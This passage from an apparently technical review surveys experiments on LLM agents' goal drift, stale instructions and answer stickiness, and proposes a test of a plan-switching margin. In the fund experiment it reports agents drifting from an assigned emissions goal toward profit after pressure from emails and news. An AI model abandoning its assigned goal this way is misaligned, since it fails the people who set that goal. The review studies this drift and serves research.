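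Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of drift from 0 to 1, each relative to an agent that had pursued only the emissions goal. Drift through action meant putting too little of the available money into low-emission shares, and drift through inaction meant failing to sell the old high-emission ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs. Its drift through inaction reached 0.72 in the hardest case, where 64 quarters of profit-seeking were followed by emails and news articles that favoured profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without such pressure. The agents generally drifted more after longer profit-seeking phases, and more through inaction than through action.

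Three further experiments looked for the cause:

- Replacing the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token mostly produced much less drift, so the length of the text was not the main cause.
- Replacing the agents' own earlier replies with meaningless text made them increasingly likely to go on failing at the task, as if they were copying the pattern. Most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.
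- Deleting the conversation but leaving the shares in place removed the tendency to drift more after longer phases.

The deletion experiment is the most informative because the agents had the same shares and goal and lacked only the record of their past choices. The record therefore produced hysteresis that nobody had designed, and this hysteresis was stronger the longer the old goal had been in use. In adaptive control, a running total that never discounts old data has the same effect.

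Agents often need their history, so deleting it isn't a general solution. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents that imitate their own earlier replies, but also finds that removing all history significantly lowers their performance.

The fund experiment also tested whether agents would abandon a goal they should have kept. Some agents had a single goal throughout but received messages urging them to adopt another. When the instructions stated the goal only briefly, all four models drifted towards the rival goal. Telling them to pursue only their assigned goal reduced this drift significantly. But the agents that had to change from profits to emissions always received such firm instructions, and most of them still drifted. Firm instructions therefore helped agents to keep a goal more than they helped agents to return to one.

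### Outdated instructions

In *Beyond the Attention Stability Boundary*, Shehata and Li (2026) use "Attention Latch" to mean an agent's tendency to follow an old request after the user has changed it. They took recorded conversations about services such as hotels and restaurants, added a change of mind by the user, and surrounded the important facts with up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text. In their remedy, one model writes a short procedure based on the new request, and a second model follows that procedure.

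In a test that included planted instructions for the old request and required the agent to connect three separate facts, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 0.1 per cent of 1,000 cases without this procedure and in 71.6 per cent with it. But in an easier test with as much irrelevant text, it succeeded in 94.2 per cent of cases without the procedure.

Shehata and Li call the collapse a physical limit of the model's attention. Their control experiment contradicts this, because GPT-5.4 reached 100 per cent on the hard test when it simply criticised and corrected its first answer. The procedure helped some other models more on the easier test, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 53.8 to 92.5 per cent.

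*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested newer models on records of changing information. In the hardest task, a log listed 2,048 operations that moved parcels between slots or changed software builds, and the model had to work out the current contents of one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Claude's answers ran out of space. Both were right in all 40 cases when the prompt listed the current contents. Working from the log requires thousands of steps of bookkeeping, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model preferred old information.

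Simpler tests show that preference more clearly. When one value changed repeatedly, 331 of the 333 errors made by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were old values of the right item. In similar tests with conversations, Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. When the model answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of about 85 per cent, so the model failed to use information that was in its internal state.

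One explanation is that the old values together get more attention than the current one. A model that copies values in proportion to the attention it gives them would copy the current value only 2 times in 10 if that value got twice as much attention as each of eight old ones. Repeating an old value can make this worse, even in a reminder that it is out of date. When Guo and colleagues moved such a reminder closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old answers with the reminder in either position.

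The results were much better on tasks closer to planning. Guo and colleagues gave four reasoning models 96 purchasing and scheduling problems whose constraints changed along the way. Each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of them, and the rest were invalid, cut off or lost to technical failures. These newer models therefore had little trouble switching when the changes were few and clear.

Whether an agent repeats finished work can depend as much on the form of the task as on the model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), agents received a new order for a step they had already finished. One model repeated the step in 34 per cent of written replies, even after it was told in a message that the step was done and should not be redone. When the agents used software tools instead of written replies, neither of the two models tested repeated the step after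 that message.

An agent may also keep an outdated instruction because checking it takes some of the agent's limited steps. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing a rule that no longer applied. They rarely checked the original source when they could use only two of their six actions for checking, but did so in 88.7 per cent of cases when they could use four.

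Robots may have a similar problem. *DeRail* (2026) gave a robot's control model a new instruction either at the start of a task or after 24 steps. The later instruction shifted the model's visual attention about half as much as the earlier one, and the attention often stayed on the old target. This result doesn't measure how often the robot fails.

### Changing an answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of showing a model its earlier choice. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. When it chose again, the prompt either showed its first answer or hid it.

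Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, it changed its answer in 39.2 per cent of cases with the first answer visible and 85.0 per cent with it hidden. The question and the advice were the same in both conditions, so the visible answer worked like a margin in favour of the incumbent. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

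Simple copying doesn't explain this. In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and the prompt sometimes showed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed that answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when the prompt showed its real answer.

A model that keeps its answer more often isn't necessarily too stubborn, because Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. With two options, a rational chooser should switch only if its confidence in its first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. These are the results when the first answer was hidden:

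| Adviser's stated accuracy | Rational switching point | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice no more accurate than a coin toss should never change an answer, yet it often did. Opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence by more than enough to cancel this overreaction. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 30 percentage points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was shown. Hiding earlier answers would therefore remove the boost in confidence but leave the overreaction to opposing advice uncorrected.

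Recognising that an answer is in doubt doesn't guarantee a change either. In *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5-mini recognised in 95.4 per cent of cases that new evidence weakened a conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer in only 20.3 per cent. The order of the questions affected some of the results. A test of an agent that replans should therefore measure separately whether it notices a problem with its plan and whether it drops the plan.

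### Testing a margin directly

None of these experiments tests the same agent with and without a margin on plan scores. Wang and colleagues' penalty comes closest, but it applies to the scores of individual words. SmartSwitch checks only the abandoned thought's score against its threshold, so it can return the model to a thought that scores 0.71 even if the replacement would score 0.95. The studies of goals, instructions and answers measure how strongly a model's past affects it, but they do not set a margin.

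A direct test of a rule such as commit-with-margin would give every version of an agent the same plans and scores and vary only the margin, starting from zero. Timers and overrides would have to stay fixed to keep their effects separate from the margin's. Some tasks should stay unchanged while the agent works, so that most switches are waste. In others, the current plan should fail or a much better one should appear, so that researchers can measure how long the margin delays a necessary switch.

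If about half the runs succeed, such a test would need about 1,600 independent runs with each margin to reliably detect a 5-point difference in success rate between two margins, and about 9,800 to detect a 2-point difference. Testing both margins on the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but 30 contest problems would still be far too few.
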